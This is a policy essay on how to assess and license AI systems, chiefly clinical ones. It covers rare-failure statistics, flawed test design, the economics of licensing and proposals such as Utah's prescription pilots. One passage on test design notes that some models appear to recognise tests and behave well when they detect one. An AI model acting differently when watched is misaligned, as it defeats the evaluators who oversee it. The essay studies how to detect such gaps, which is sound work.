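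Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. It is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence that a general-purpose language model almost never fails dangerously, but a simple safeguard around the model, such as a maximum dose, might justify that confidence for one kind of failure. The records also have to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that if a car's records count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic.

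Testers can also make each test more informative by actively looking for failures. Kaur imagines a team of experts whose attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team's attack on a model fails, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed list of prompts would give about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence if the team succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, because its attacks would then do little to separate acceptable models from dangerous ones.

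### Forecasts from near-failures

A model that refuses a dangerous request today may comply with the same request one time in 10,000. An ordinary test records a pass and throws this information away. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test:

1. Collect questions like those that users will ask, for example 1,000 of them.
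2. For each question, estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

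The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

Suppose that 1 question in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of getting a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it falls by the same factor of two thirds each time the number of questions grows tenfold, so it is about 2.7 for 1 question in 10,000 and 1.8 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions should therefore get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even though a test that asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

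Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, but across all the set sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50. A bell curve fitted to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the danger in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

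The forecast fails if users ask different questions from those in the test, or if attackers change their questions after seeing how the model responds. Luck can also skew it, since it depends on only ten questions, and a small test set may not reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. Jones and colleagues checked the forecast only for up to 1,000 times as many questions as were in the test, while a popular model may answer billions.

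Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this number by sampling from an altered, unsafe version of the model and correcting for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real model, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. An outside authority could do this only if the developer gave it access to the model's internal workings.

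### Why 30,000 tests may be worth far fewer

The rule of three assumes independent tests, correct marking and cases that resemble real use. AI tests often fall short on all three.

Test writers often produce many questions from one template. Suppose 30,000 questions come from 1,200 templates with 25 versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Kaur's correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 8,800 independent tests. Repeated answers to the same question are also correlated. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of prompt-model combinations produced no failures in three attempts, while several prompts failed all three times. Three answers to each of 10,000 questions therefore provide less evidence than one answer to each of 30,000.

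Readers can't always correct for this using published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' claims of zero or nearly zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and in one report Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. The paper notes that if a developer reports a rate of 0% without the number of tests, there may still have been failures, because the developer may have rounded.

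According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent will eventually lose confidence as a perfect record grows longer, because the tests start to look as if they are all repeating one another. A few failures in the record can allow confidence to keep growing.

Errors in the answer key matter more as the required failure rate falls. If the key is wrong for 1% of 30,000 questions, a perfect system will appear to fail 300 times. Experts can recheck those 300, but they have no reason to recheck a wrong answer that matches a wrong key. This is a realistic concern, since nearly half of the airline tasks in τ-bench had errors.

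Models may also have seen test questions during training. If a model has memorised the answers to half of 30,000 questions, only the other half provide much evidence about how it handles new cases. A test with no failures then rules out failure rates above about 1 in 5,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep some test questions secret.

When another AI model does the marking, it will miss some failures. If it misses a random fifth of them, 30,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 1 in 8,000. If it misses every failure of one kind, such as a plausible but wrong dose, no number of tests will reveal them. Missing a whole kind of failure is more likely when the marker and the system come from the same developer and share weaknesses. Testers can check the marker by planting known failures among the answers.

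Some models show signs of recognising tests. If a model behaves well whenever it detects one, all 30,000 results depend on whether it detected the test, and more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence. Kaur recommends first trying the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often the test reveals it. That rate makes a clean result more meaningful, but it still overstates the result's value if the new model is better at recognising tests than the reference model.

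Finally, the test may not resemble real use. If a kind of request never appears in a test, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often the system fails at it. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real questions that people asked chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real questions. The real questions were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

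Running more tests can make up for test questions that are related to each other, or for a marker that misses failures at random, but not for a model that recognises when it is being tested or for requests that the testers left out.

### Releasing a system in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale use can show with confidence that a self-driving car is safe, but large-scale use is hard to justify without that confidence. The paper's answer combines careful engineering before release with feedback afterward.

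Staged release keeps early use small. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a method that ties the size of each stage to the evidence so far. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for example, a system that has completed 1,000 uses without a failure has a 91% chance of completing the next 100 without one. If it does, the next stage can be slightly larger. By the same formula, the system has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a million uses without a failure. Stages can limit how many people are using the system when the first failure is discovered, but they don't prevent that failure.

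A stage with 1,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. A stage with 30,000 uses has a 95% chance, and on average it includes three. The number of people harmed before anyone reacts depends on the share of failures that monitors notice. If they notice every failure, they can stop the system after the first. If they notice one in ten, ten failures will happen, on average, by the time they notice one. This is true whatever the failure rate, although rarer failures take longer to add up.

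Early users bear most of this risk, and with cars, pedestrians who never agreed to take part also bear it. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, argue that considering only safety at introduction can mislead policymakers, because a small risk now may lead to larger gains later. That is a good argument for allowing some early risk, but the people harmed early may not be the ones who gain. Kalra and Paddock propose that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability in pilot studies. If a physician checks each decision before it takes effect, as in the first stages of Utah's pilots, patients are exposed only to mistakes the physician misses.

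Monitoring works badly when harm is slow to appear or hard to trace to the system. Attackers may also ignore a small pilot and wait for the full release. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, an authority can't wait for one to happen before finding out that the system is unsafe.

### Narrowing the scope

Narrowing a system's scope reduces the number of tests needed and makes it easier to choose realistic ones, although it doesn't detect failures. A system with five case types instead of 50 needs about 150,000 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in each type. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing what surrounds the software so that nobody has to rely on it being extremely reliable. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which a safety analysis could never assume that safety-critical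 software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must also have a separate safety mechanism.

A narrow scope protects people only if someone enforces it. Software can easily block a request for an unlisted medicine, but a request for a listed one may come from a patient whose illness has changed in a way the record doesn't show. Testers who work from the record will miss such cases too.

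People whose requests are outside the scope lose out. Some will see a doctor instead, and others will go without care. No monitoring system will count these cases as failures, so an authority that looks only at the approved system's results will tend to set the scope too narrowly. The authority can reduce this harm by starting with a narrow scope and adding case types one at a time, with new tests for each.

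### Whether testers can afford to measure the differences

The argument's fourth premise was that testers can measure hidden differences at a tolerable cost. They clearly can when the weak spots are large and in known case types. System B fails half of its type-10 cases, so five independent tests of that type would reveal the weakness 97% of the time. Ruling out failure rates above 1% in each of 50 case types takes about 15,000 tests with no failures, which is affordable for most systems whose outputs software can mark.

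The premise also holds for failure rates near 1 in 10,000 if the scope is narrow and the marking is reliable. It doesn't hold for failure rates of 1 in a million across many case types, or for weak spots in case types that nobody has thought of. An authority therefore has little excuse not to look for large weak spots, but it should distrust any claim based on testing alone that a general-purpose model will almost never cause a disaster.

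## Reasons for keeping a simple pass mark

Finding a system's weak spots helps only if the authority then makes better decisions. The argument's fifth premise is that it will. Defenders of simple pass marks have several reasons to doubt this premise, many of them from economics, where researchers have studied minimum standards for decades.

### Every authorization needs a threshold

An authority still needs a threshold when it has the full distribution of results. To set a pass mark on the average, it has to choose only one number, but to limit the worst-group rate, it also has to choose the case types and the number of tests for each. People can dispute each of these choices, and different criteria for the tail can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Judging systems by the distribution therefore still involves arbitrary choices, and may involve more of them.

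The defender is right about this, but approval can come with conditions. If the authority has System B's results by case type, it can exclude type 10 requests, have a physician decide them, or make the developer warn users about them.

Those conditions need thresholds too, such as the failure rate at which a physician has to step in. But misplacing one of these thresholds does less damage than misplacing the pass mark. If the authority makes physicians step in slightly too often, they do some unnecessary work, whereas a slightly too strict pass mark keeps everyone from using the system.

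### Leland's model of minimum standards

Hayne Leland, in *Quacks, lemons and licensing* (1979), modelled a market in which providers know how good they are but buyers don't. The blog Healthcare Economist works through the equations. Providers' quality *q* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a provider of quality *q* could earn *R*(*q*) elsewhere, with better providers able to earn more. Buyers can judge only the average quality, so all providers charge the same price *p*, which depends on that average and on the quantity supplied. The best providers can earn more elsewhere and stay out. If the best one who joins has quality *q*\*, the quantity supplied is *q*\* and the average quality is *q*\*/2, so

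*R*(*q*\*) = *p*(*q*\*/2, *q*\*)

A minimum standard *L* excludes everyone below it. The average quality rises to (*q*\* + *L*)/2, so buyers will pay more and some better providers join. But the standard also excludes providers some people would have been glad to hire.

Suppose 1,000 doctors could each earn between $0 and $100 elsewhere in the time one visit takes, with the amounts spread evenly over that range. A visit is worth 50% more to the patient than the doctor could earn elsewhere. With no standard, the doctors who accept a given price could earn half of it elsewhere on average, so an average visit is worth only three quarters of the price. Patients refuse to pay, and the market collapses. The table shows what happens if a standard excludes the weakest doctors. The gain from a visit is its value to the patient minus what the doctor could have earned elsewhere.

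| Standard excludes doctors who could earn less than | Doctors working | Average gain per visit | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0 | – | $0 |
| $20 | 400 | $20 | $8,000 |
| $33 | 667 | $33 | $22,200 |
| $50 | 500 | $37.50 | $18,750 |
| $80 | 200 | $45 | $9,000 |

The total gain is highest when the standard excludes a third of the doctors. The average gain per visit keeps rising at stricter standards, so an authority that looked only at the doctors it had licensed would think every increase in the standard was an improvement.

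If patients could see each doctor's quality, all 1,000 would work and the total gain would be $25,000, more than under any minimum standard. Leland likewise says that minimum standards are generally not ideal, though they help in some cases. They help most when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price, and when good quality costs little to provide. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, which is a reason to be careful about letting leading AI developers write their competitors' tests.

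Later economists were more sceptical of licensing. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, concluded that buyers' inability to judge quality does not by itself justify licensing. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* presents a model in which better information for buyers increases overall welfare, while a minimum standard reduces it by shrinking the supply of skilled people. This result favours publishing detailed results over raising the pass mark.

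### Midwives, teachers and other licensed workers

The history of American midwives is good evidence that a first licence can save lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studied the years from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states introduced licences for midwives. Women typically gave birth at home with a single attendant, so shared care didn't complicate the study as it does studies of hospital doctors. About 650 mothers died for every 100,000 births, and licensing reduced this by 7% to 8%, or about 50 deaths. If midwives attended 40% of births and only their patients benefited, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

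Licensing did not clearly change the number of professional midwives. But there are no figures for the untrained neighbours and relatives who also delivered babies, so licensing could still have left some women without help.

Tightening the requirements for an existing licence seems to do much less for health. Anderson and colleagues cite a study of Air Force recruits, which found that recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others. There was some evidence that the stricter rules made basic dental work more expensive.

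*The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) finds that stricter rules did make a difference at the bottom of the distribution. The study covers 26,280 American teachers who started work between 1991 and 2007, and scores each state on 37 licensing requirements. It measures a teacher's quality by the average admission test scores at the teacher's college. In theory, stricter licensing can drive away both weak candidates, who find the requirements harder, and strong candidates, who have better-paid alternatives.

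Among secondary teachers, a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness raised the 10th percentile of quality by 0.14 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that is about the distance from the 10th percentile to the 13th. Neither the average nor the 90th percentile changed significantly, although the data can't rule out a loss of strong teachers nearly as large as the gain at the bottom. The improvement came from requirements to take academic courses, not from tests, and there was no clear effect on elementary teachers. The benefit to pupils is uncertain, because attending a selective college doesn't make someone good at teaching.

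Neither study measures the full cost of licensing to workers and customers. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to measure it for occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raised wages but reduced employment. Customers valued the improvement in quality at only 80% of the increase in price, so a licence that added $10 to a bill gave them $8 worth of extra quality. Workers recovered 60% of what the licence cost them. The overall loss was 12% of the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation. But as the Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* notes, we can infer little from these results about medicine or law, which every state licenses.

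The best historical argument for a simple pass mark is the case of the midwives, who once faced no outside test. Many AI systems face none today, and introducing a simple pass mark may achieve most of what any standard could. Where an authority already has a pass mark, refining it may bring much smaller gains, as with the dentists.

### When the alternative is no service

Refusing one AI system often does less harm than refusing one doctor, because the developer of an approved system can run more copies to meet the demand. But the harm is great when a rule excludes every system that does a particular job, or the only one that works in a patient's language.

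Stricter requirements can leave some people without a service. Larsen and colleagues cite research on child care in which stricter educational requirements for staff improved the care but also raised prices, so fewer children received it. Licences can also expand a service. Jessica Kiser finds that home births rose by 20% to 30% when American states licensed midwives who weren't nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Utah's agreements with AI companies likewise open up a new service, so stricter terms would delay access to it.

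Whether a weak AI system is better than nothing depends on what happens to people without it. Suppose that type 10 is a disease that seriously harms 10% of untreated patients, 2% of those who get the right treatment and 15% of those who get the wrong one. System B chooses correctly half the time, so 8.5% of its patients are seriously harmed. A doctor who is right 95% of the time would reduce that to about 2.7%. Excluding type 10 from B's scope therefore helps patients who can see a doctor and hurts those who can't. If the wrong treatment harmed 30% of patients, 16% of B's patients would be harmed, and even patients with no doctor would be better off without B.

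An authority could allow B to treat type 10 only in places without doctors. Many people would object to giving the worst-served patients a system that is too weak for everyone else, but on the first set of numbers a complete ban would leave those patients slightly worse off. The authority needs to know more than B's average to make this choice well, so detailed results can also keep it from restricting a useful system too strictly.

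Collecting those results is itself a barrier. The 1.5 million tests in the earlier example would cost about $7.65 million if physicians marked them. A developer handling 10 million requests could recover this by charging about 77 cents more per request, but one handling 100,000, perhaps in a less common language, would have to charge about $77 more. Carl Shapiro showed that even the best quality standards generally exclude some things that people would like to buy. An authority therefore can't aim to admit everything useful, but it should at least count what it excludes.

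### Whether coarse grades inform people better

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows how publishing more detail can leave buyers less informed, because candidates of middling quality may avoid a certification scheme that would publish their exact scores.

Suppose AI systems have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own system's score, and buyers pay $1 for each point they expect a system to have. Certification costs the developer $40 in fees and trouble.

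With exact grades, a system that scores 80 sells for $80, which leaves its developer $40 after paying $40 for certification. If no system below 80 is certified, uncertified systems average 40 and sell for $40. The developer of the 80-point system therefore gains nothing by applying, so only developers with higher-scoring systems apply, and buyers learn almost nothing about the rest.

If the certifier reports only whether a system scored at least 50, systems that pass average 75 and the others average 25. A pass is worth $50 and costs $40, so every system above 50 applies. A third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors", reports a plain pass for scores between 40 and 80 and the exact score above 80. The table shows the average squared difference between a system's true score and the score buyers expect.

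| Scheme | Systems that apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | Above 80 | 427 |
| Pass or fail | Above 50 | 208 |
| Honors | Above 40 | 107 |

The advantage of pass/fail depends on the cost of certification. If certification cost $10 instead of $40, every system above 20 would be submitted for an exact grade, and the error would fall to about 7. In the model, the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honors, but as certification gets cheaper, the honors scheme reports nearly all scores exactly.

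This logic applies only to voluntary schemes, and product labels follow the pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, and only five of them gave exact grades or had more than a few levels. By contrast, all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. When Congress had the FTC consider replacing those figures with star ratings, the agency found that consumers learned most from the exact costs.

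This argument for coarse grades fails if the law requires AI systems to pass a test, because a developer with a middling system can't hide its score by declining to be tested. The argument is stronger where testing is voluntary, since a developer might let outsiders test a system only if they agree to publish no more than a pass. Even then, it relies on a model in which quality is a single number that the developer already knows. But systems A and B both score 95, so exact grades wouldn't distinguish them, and B's developer may not know that type 10 is a problem.

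Coarse grades can also make people work harder, as Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) argue in *Grading exams*. Suppose a strong student scores 80 without studying and 90 if she studies, while a weaker student scores 50 without studying and 70 if he studies. If they care only about their rank and the teacher publishes exact scores, neither has a reason to study, because the strong student will come first either way. If the teacher reports only who reached 85, she has to study to finish ahead of him.

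This result holds only if students care mainly about rank. AI developers do compete for first place in public rankings, but they also earn money by doing a job better or more cheaply. Coarse grades can also reduce effort, as they seem to have done at the college that made first-semester courses pass/fail. Under a 90% pass mark, a developer whose system already averages 95% gains nothing from fixing type 10. An authority that wants a threshold to increase effort should apply it to what it wants improved, such as performance on the case type the system handles worst.

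### One number is easier to enforce

If a system scores 93% and the pass mark is 95%, everyone can see why it failed. The developer can challenge the marking or ask for another test, but would find it much harder to contest a refusal based on an official's overall impression of a dozen measures.

Early midwifery laws differed in how clearly they defined who qualified. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, with no exam, while California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma from a recognized school and a pass in a state exam. Anderson and colleagues found that licensing seemed to save more lives in states that required graduation from a recognized school, though this could be due to either clearer rules or better training. The effect was also largest in cities, where officials appear to have enforced the laws more strictly.

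A long list of measures also lets a developer advertise whichever one looks best. A's developer could publish its worst-group rate, and B's could publish its pass^5. Luck helps too. Suppose a new version is no better than the old one, and each of twelve independent measures has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by accident. There is then a 46% chance that at least one of them will. (The twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues used overlap, so the chance for those would probably be lower.)

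Coarse categories may discourage a biased tester from exaggerating. Goel and Thakor's *Information reliability and welfare* models credit rating agencies that partly serve the companies they rate. Such an agency would like to exaggerate a little, but prefers the truth to a large exaggeration. If it can award any score, it might give 75 to a company that deserves 70. If its only choices are categories that investors read as 50, 70 and 90, exaggerating would mean adding 20 points, so it may report honestly. The same could be true of an AI tester that depends on developers for business, although it would still be tempted to exaggerate in borderline cases.

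These are good reasons for the authority to choose a short list of measures, set limits before testing, and require the developer to publish the results in full. They don't justify using only the average. Utah's two conditions for AI diagnosis, one on the average and one on the tail, are nearly as easy to check as a single pass mark.

Developers can satisfy any rule without improving their systems much. A developer that needs one more point on its average score can work on the easiest common cases and ignore the weak ones. Under a worst-group limit, it could make the system refuse nearly every difficult request, so an authority that uses such a limit also needs to count refusals.

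### Doctors have weak spots too

In the early 1900s, doctors and health officials blamed midwives for the infections that killed many new mothers, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. But according to Anderson and colleagues, studies from the time provide strong evidence that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors overused forceps and carried infections from other patients. Families also called doctors to difficult births, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a strict limit on deaths that applied only to midwives could have sent women to more dangerous attendants.

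A limit on AI systems alone could have the same effect. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases of each of ten types. Its doctors fail in 6% of cases in types 1 to 9 and 12% in type 10. An AI system fails in 2% and 15%, respectively.

| Who decides | Failures in types 1 to 9 | Failures in type 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| AI system | 180 | 150 | 330 |
| AI system for types 1 to 9, doctors for type 10 | 180 | 120 | 300 |

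A rule that rejects any AI system whose failure rate exceeds 10% in its worst group would exclude this one and double the number of failures. The doctors would also break this rule, but nobody applies it to them.

Rejecting the AI could still be right if failures in type 10 are much worse than the others. If each one counts as much as *w* failures elsewhere, the AI's weighted total is 180 + 150*w* and the doctors' is 540 + 120*w*. The doctors do better only when *w* is more than 12, which is plausible if type-10 failures kill people and the others cause a week's delay. But for any positive *w*, giving type 10 to the doctors and the rest to the AI is better than using either alone, and the clinic can do that only if it knows the results by case type.

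The comparison requires figures for the doctors patients would actually see, and these are often missing. An average also doesn't show whether failures are correlated. If the AI's 15% comes from a fault that affects every clinic at once, an authority might reasonably hold it to a higher standard than doctors whose mistakes are scattered.

### When a pass mark is enough

A pass mark for average performance is enough when a system has a narrow scope, its tasks are much alike and a failure does about the same harm wherever it occurs. It can also be enough when a competent person checks every result before it takes effect, as long as someone has measured how many mistakes that person catches. If performance above a certain level makes little difference to outcomes, as may be true of doctors' exam scores, a pass mark at that level leaves out little that matters. Where there is no authorization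 test, introducing a simple one quickly is probably better than spending years designing a perfect one.

A simple pass mark is not enough when a system handles many kinds of cases, some failures are far worse than others, and users can't tell which answers to distrust. The fifth premise holds in that situation if the authority uses the measurements mainly to limit the system's scope or add supervision, and compares the system's performance on each weak case type with the care the people affected would otherwise get. It fails if the authority refuses every system that performs badly in its worst cases, because that rule could easily do more harm than the pass mark it replaced.

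## Licences for clinical AI

Several schemes would let AI systems do parts of a doctor's job, and some are based on the idea of a licence. Bressman and colleagues note that a bill in the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe medicines without human sign-off. Utah already allows something close to that for a few uses. The schemes require different evidence from companies, and only some of that evidence would reveal a system like B, which is right 95% of the time overall but only half the time in one of ten case types.

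### An exam and a residency for AI

The proposal by Bressman and colleagues follows a doctor's career. Penn LDI describes these stages:

1. The system passes "AI national board examinations", which test it on a fixed list of competencies.
2. It works under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", which are health systems with expertise in AI.
3. It gets a licence for stated functions, such as interpreting images, in stated groups of patients and with a stated degree of autonomy.
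4. Each health system that uses it decides which of those functions to allow, tracks the results and can switch it off.
5. Every year, the system retakes updated tests of each competency, and the licensing board reviews its clinical results.

Ideally, a new federal board would run the licensing. The FDA could still assess systems before release, so that developers wouldn't need to apply in 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline. A board could put a system on probation, demand a patch or revoke the licence, and a public database would list disciplined systems. For high-risk functions, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy.

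One possible pass mark is the median score of recent human candidates on each of the three USMLE exams. This would be much stricter than the human standard, because about half of candidates would miss it on any one exam, and most of them still pass and become doctors. But current AI models would probably meet it easily, and it wouldn't separate A from B. If the questions covered the ten case types equally, both systems would answer 95% of them correctly. A model can also do very well on one test and fail another, as Llama 3 did when it named the right conditions but chose the wrong course of action.

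The supervised stage is more promising. A physician who had to correct every second decision about blood thinners would soon notice the pattern. However, the implementation centers would have AI expertise, and their patients may differ from those of a small rural clinic. If few of the centers' patients had type-10 conditions, B could finish its residency with a good record. Monitoring at each hospital is supposed to catch the weakness later, but a small hospital may see too few cases to distinguish it from bad luck.

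Annual tests are also too infrequent for software that a developer may update several times a year, because a hospital could spend months using a version that hasn't been through the exam.

An editorial that accompanied the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a clever thought experiment and raises two practical problems. Regulators may lack the expertise, and someone has to decide who is responsible for the system. Responsibility is harder to assign than it is for doctors, because one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it for medicine, and a third may supply an add-on. If an update by the first company makes the product worse, it isn't obvious whose licence should be at risk.

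According to Penn LDI, physicians and researchers Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter also endorsed the licensing model and consider it particularly important for AI agents that plan and carry out tasks without supervision.

### A licence for the company

The model bill in the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would treat the company that runs the AI as a new type of healthcare provider and license it. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute. The physician Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) that earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. ALEC circulates a draft of the same bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, among state legislators.

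Version 2.0 came out in August 2026 and version 2.1 in September. Both include a two-year provisional licence, a standard based on human providers, and a 90-day deadline for the state to decide. The other details below are from version 2.0.

A company needs a licence for any AI that diagnoses or treats patients without human supervision. To get a full licence after the two years, it must show that its AI performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. Lawyers use that phrase to judge whether a doctor treated one patient acceptably. To turn it into a benchmark, the state regulator would need to know how often prudent doctors fail, and for many kinds of care, nobody has measured this.

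Suppose prudent doctors fail in 6% of cases of every type. A and B both fail in 5% overall, so both would meet a benchmark based on the average. Only B would fail a benchmark applied to each case type. The bill lets the regulator choose either kind, since benchmarks "may include" performance in subgroups. Under another clause, an act is within the AI's scope only if it meets the standard of care for that specific task. B's decisions about type-10 cases might therefore be unlawful from the start, but without results by case type, nobody would know until patients had been harmed.

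A regulator might not be able to require such results from every company. Any general benchmark that creates a "new material barrier to market entry" needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board that the governor appoints. There must also be substantial evidence of a risk to patients, and the benchmark must be the least restrictive rule that would address that risk. If tests by case type counted as a barrier, the regulator would need evidence of a hidden weakness before requiring the tests that could find it.

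The 90-day deadline starts when the application is complete, and an ethics review can add 30 days. If the regulator hasn't decided by the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. B's developer could honestly swear this if it didn't know about type 10. At 100 requests a day, B would make about 450 mistakes in 90 days, all in type 10.

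The Cicero Institute defends the deadline by arguing that delay also harms patients, and that people who can't get regulated AI will use consumer apps that nobody supervises. That is a fair reason to decide quickly, but a weaker reason to let a company start work before anyone has examined its evidence.

During the provisional period, the regulator can limit a company to certain places, conditions or numbers of patients, and can require physicians to check its first decisions. But the limits on places and numbers don't apply to patients who consent and whose physician attests to a high need, which includes living in an area with too few health professionals. Doctronic wrote in its proposal to Utah that all but five of the state's counties lack primary care physicians in at least part of the county, so this exception could cover a large share of patients. The exception doesn't override limits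 on conditions, so the regulator could still bar B from handling type 10.

After authorization, companies must submit annual performance reports and disclose serious harm and near misses. The benchmarks are public, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Companies must also keep a copy of each version of their system for two years, so that auditors can replay a decision. This rule exempts parts that the company can't access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model. If that developer changed the model, auditors might be unable to reproduce the decision.

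Once a company had a full licence in one state, any other state with the same law would have to license it without the two-year trial, unless the first state's rules were materially less protective or the company had disciplinary problems or wanted a wider scope. This would save companies from repeating tests, but a weakness that the first state missed could spread to all the others.

### A licence for a function

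The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, wants AI to stay under physicians' control. Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports that a resolution from the AMA's June meeting calls for laws requiring AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician and have "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy". The resolution also told the association to study licensing for autonomous AI. The AMA's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes AI as an assistive tool that should not make decisions by itself.

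The AMA's governance framework followed on October 13. According to Nonalgorithmic, its principle is that an AI system has to earn clinical authority with evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well. Although the word "licensure" appears in the framework, a footnote defines it as permission to work in a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine. The AMA would therefore authorize an AI system for a specific function, whereas the Cicero Institute would license it as a provider.

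This approach would expose B only if the function is defined narrowly enough. If the function is renewing prescriptions, B can earn its authority with a 95% average. If renewing blood thinners is a separate function, B needs separate evidence for it and won't get permission. The requirement to maintain performance depends on the same definition, because B's average could stay at 95% for years.

In an October 29 brief, the AMA proposed that developers be liable for what they build, health systems for where they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Under the Cicero bill, by contrast, the company's medical director is not automatically liable for the AI's decisions, and the bill caps the damages that patients of provisional licensees can recover for harms such as pain. Bihorac objects that the bill's licence binds a company, while a doctor's licence binds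 a person whom a board can question about a decision.

Both organisations have interests at stake. The Cicero bill contains a warning against rules that protect the incomes of existing professions, and physicians would clearly gain from a rule that keeps them in charge. Bihorac replies that the bill's damages cap, two-thirds vote and insurance provisions serve the interests of AI companies.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

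Utah's pilots are the only schemes here that have produced results. The state signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service was live by January 2026. A patient photographs an old label or pill bottle, and the AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic source of prescription data. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new one, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

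Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, which its chief executive co-wrote. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These figures are averages, and they measure a different task from the one in the pilot. A system that diagnoses new complaints well may still fail to detect that a medicine the patient already takes no longer suits them.

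Most of the evidence therefore had to come from the pilot. Under the original agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they were sent to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they were sent. They would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement named several measures, including how often physicians agreed with the AI and how often the AI approved requests, but set no threshold for any of them. A high approval rate isn't necessarily good, since the AI could raise it by renewing prescriptions too freely.

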